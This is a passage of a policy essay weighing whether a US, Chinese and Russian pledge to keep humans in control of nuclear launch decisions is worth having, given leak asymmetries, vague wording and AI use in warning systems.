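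Critics can reply that leaks are much more likely in Washington, where institutions disclose more, than in Moscow or Beijing. An American president might feel bound by a promise that the other two governments could break at little risk. This is a serious objection to any pledge that requires the United States to give up something useful, but it matters less for human control of launch, which American leaders want anyway.

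A greater danger is that the pledge will make governments and the public too confident. If "human control" satisfies everyone, fewer people may ask what information the software gives the human. An agency could connect an untested model to the warning system and still truthfully say it had kept the presidential pledge. Bessent's phrase about a human "being involved" would be even easier to satisfy.

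Vague pledges are also easy to weaken. China returned to talking about "relevant weapon systems" within months of the Lima meeting, and the United States changed its wording between 2022 and 2026, but neither had to announce that it was withdrawing anything. Russia may gain from vagueness about Perimeter, and a clear promise might take away that advantage.

On balance, the pledge is worth having for launch decisions, where the three governments have similar interests and few reasons to cheat. It is much less useful for warning and advice, because a government could rely heavily on AI there without thinking it had broken the pledge. Notice of missile tests and a hotline that officers regularly practise using would help more in those areas, although neither measure addresses human control.

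Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December 2026, at the Group of 20 summit in Florida, which Putin has said he might attend. The three governments could begin by publishing the same sentence in English, Chinese and Russian, which would be easier than inspection. The sentence would name nuclear weapons and specify who must act before a launch.
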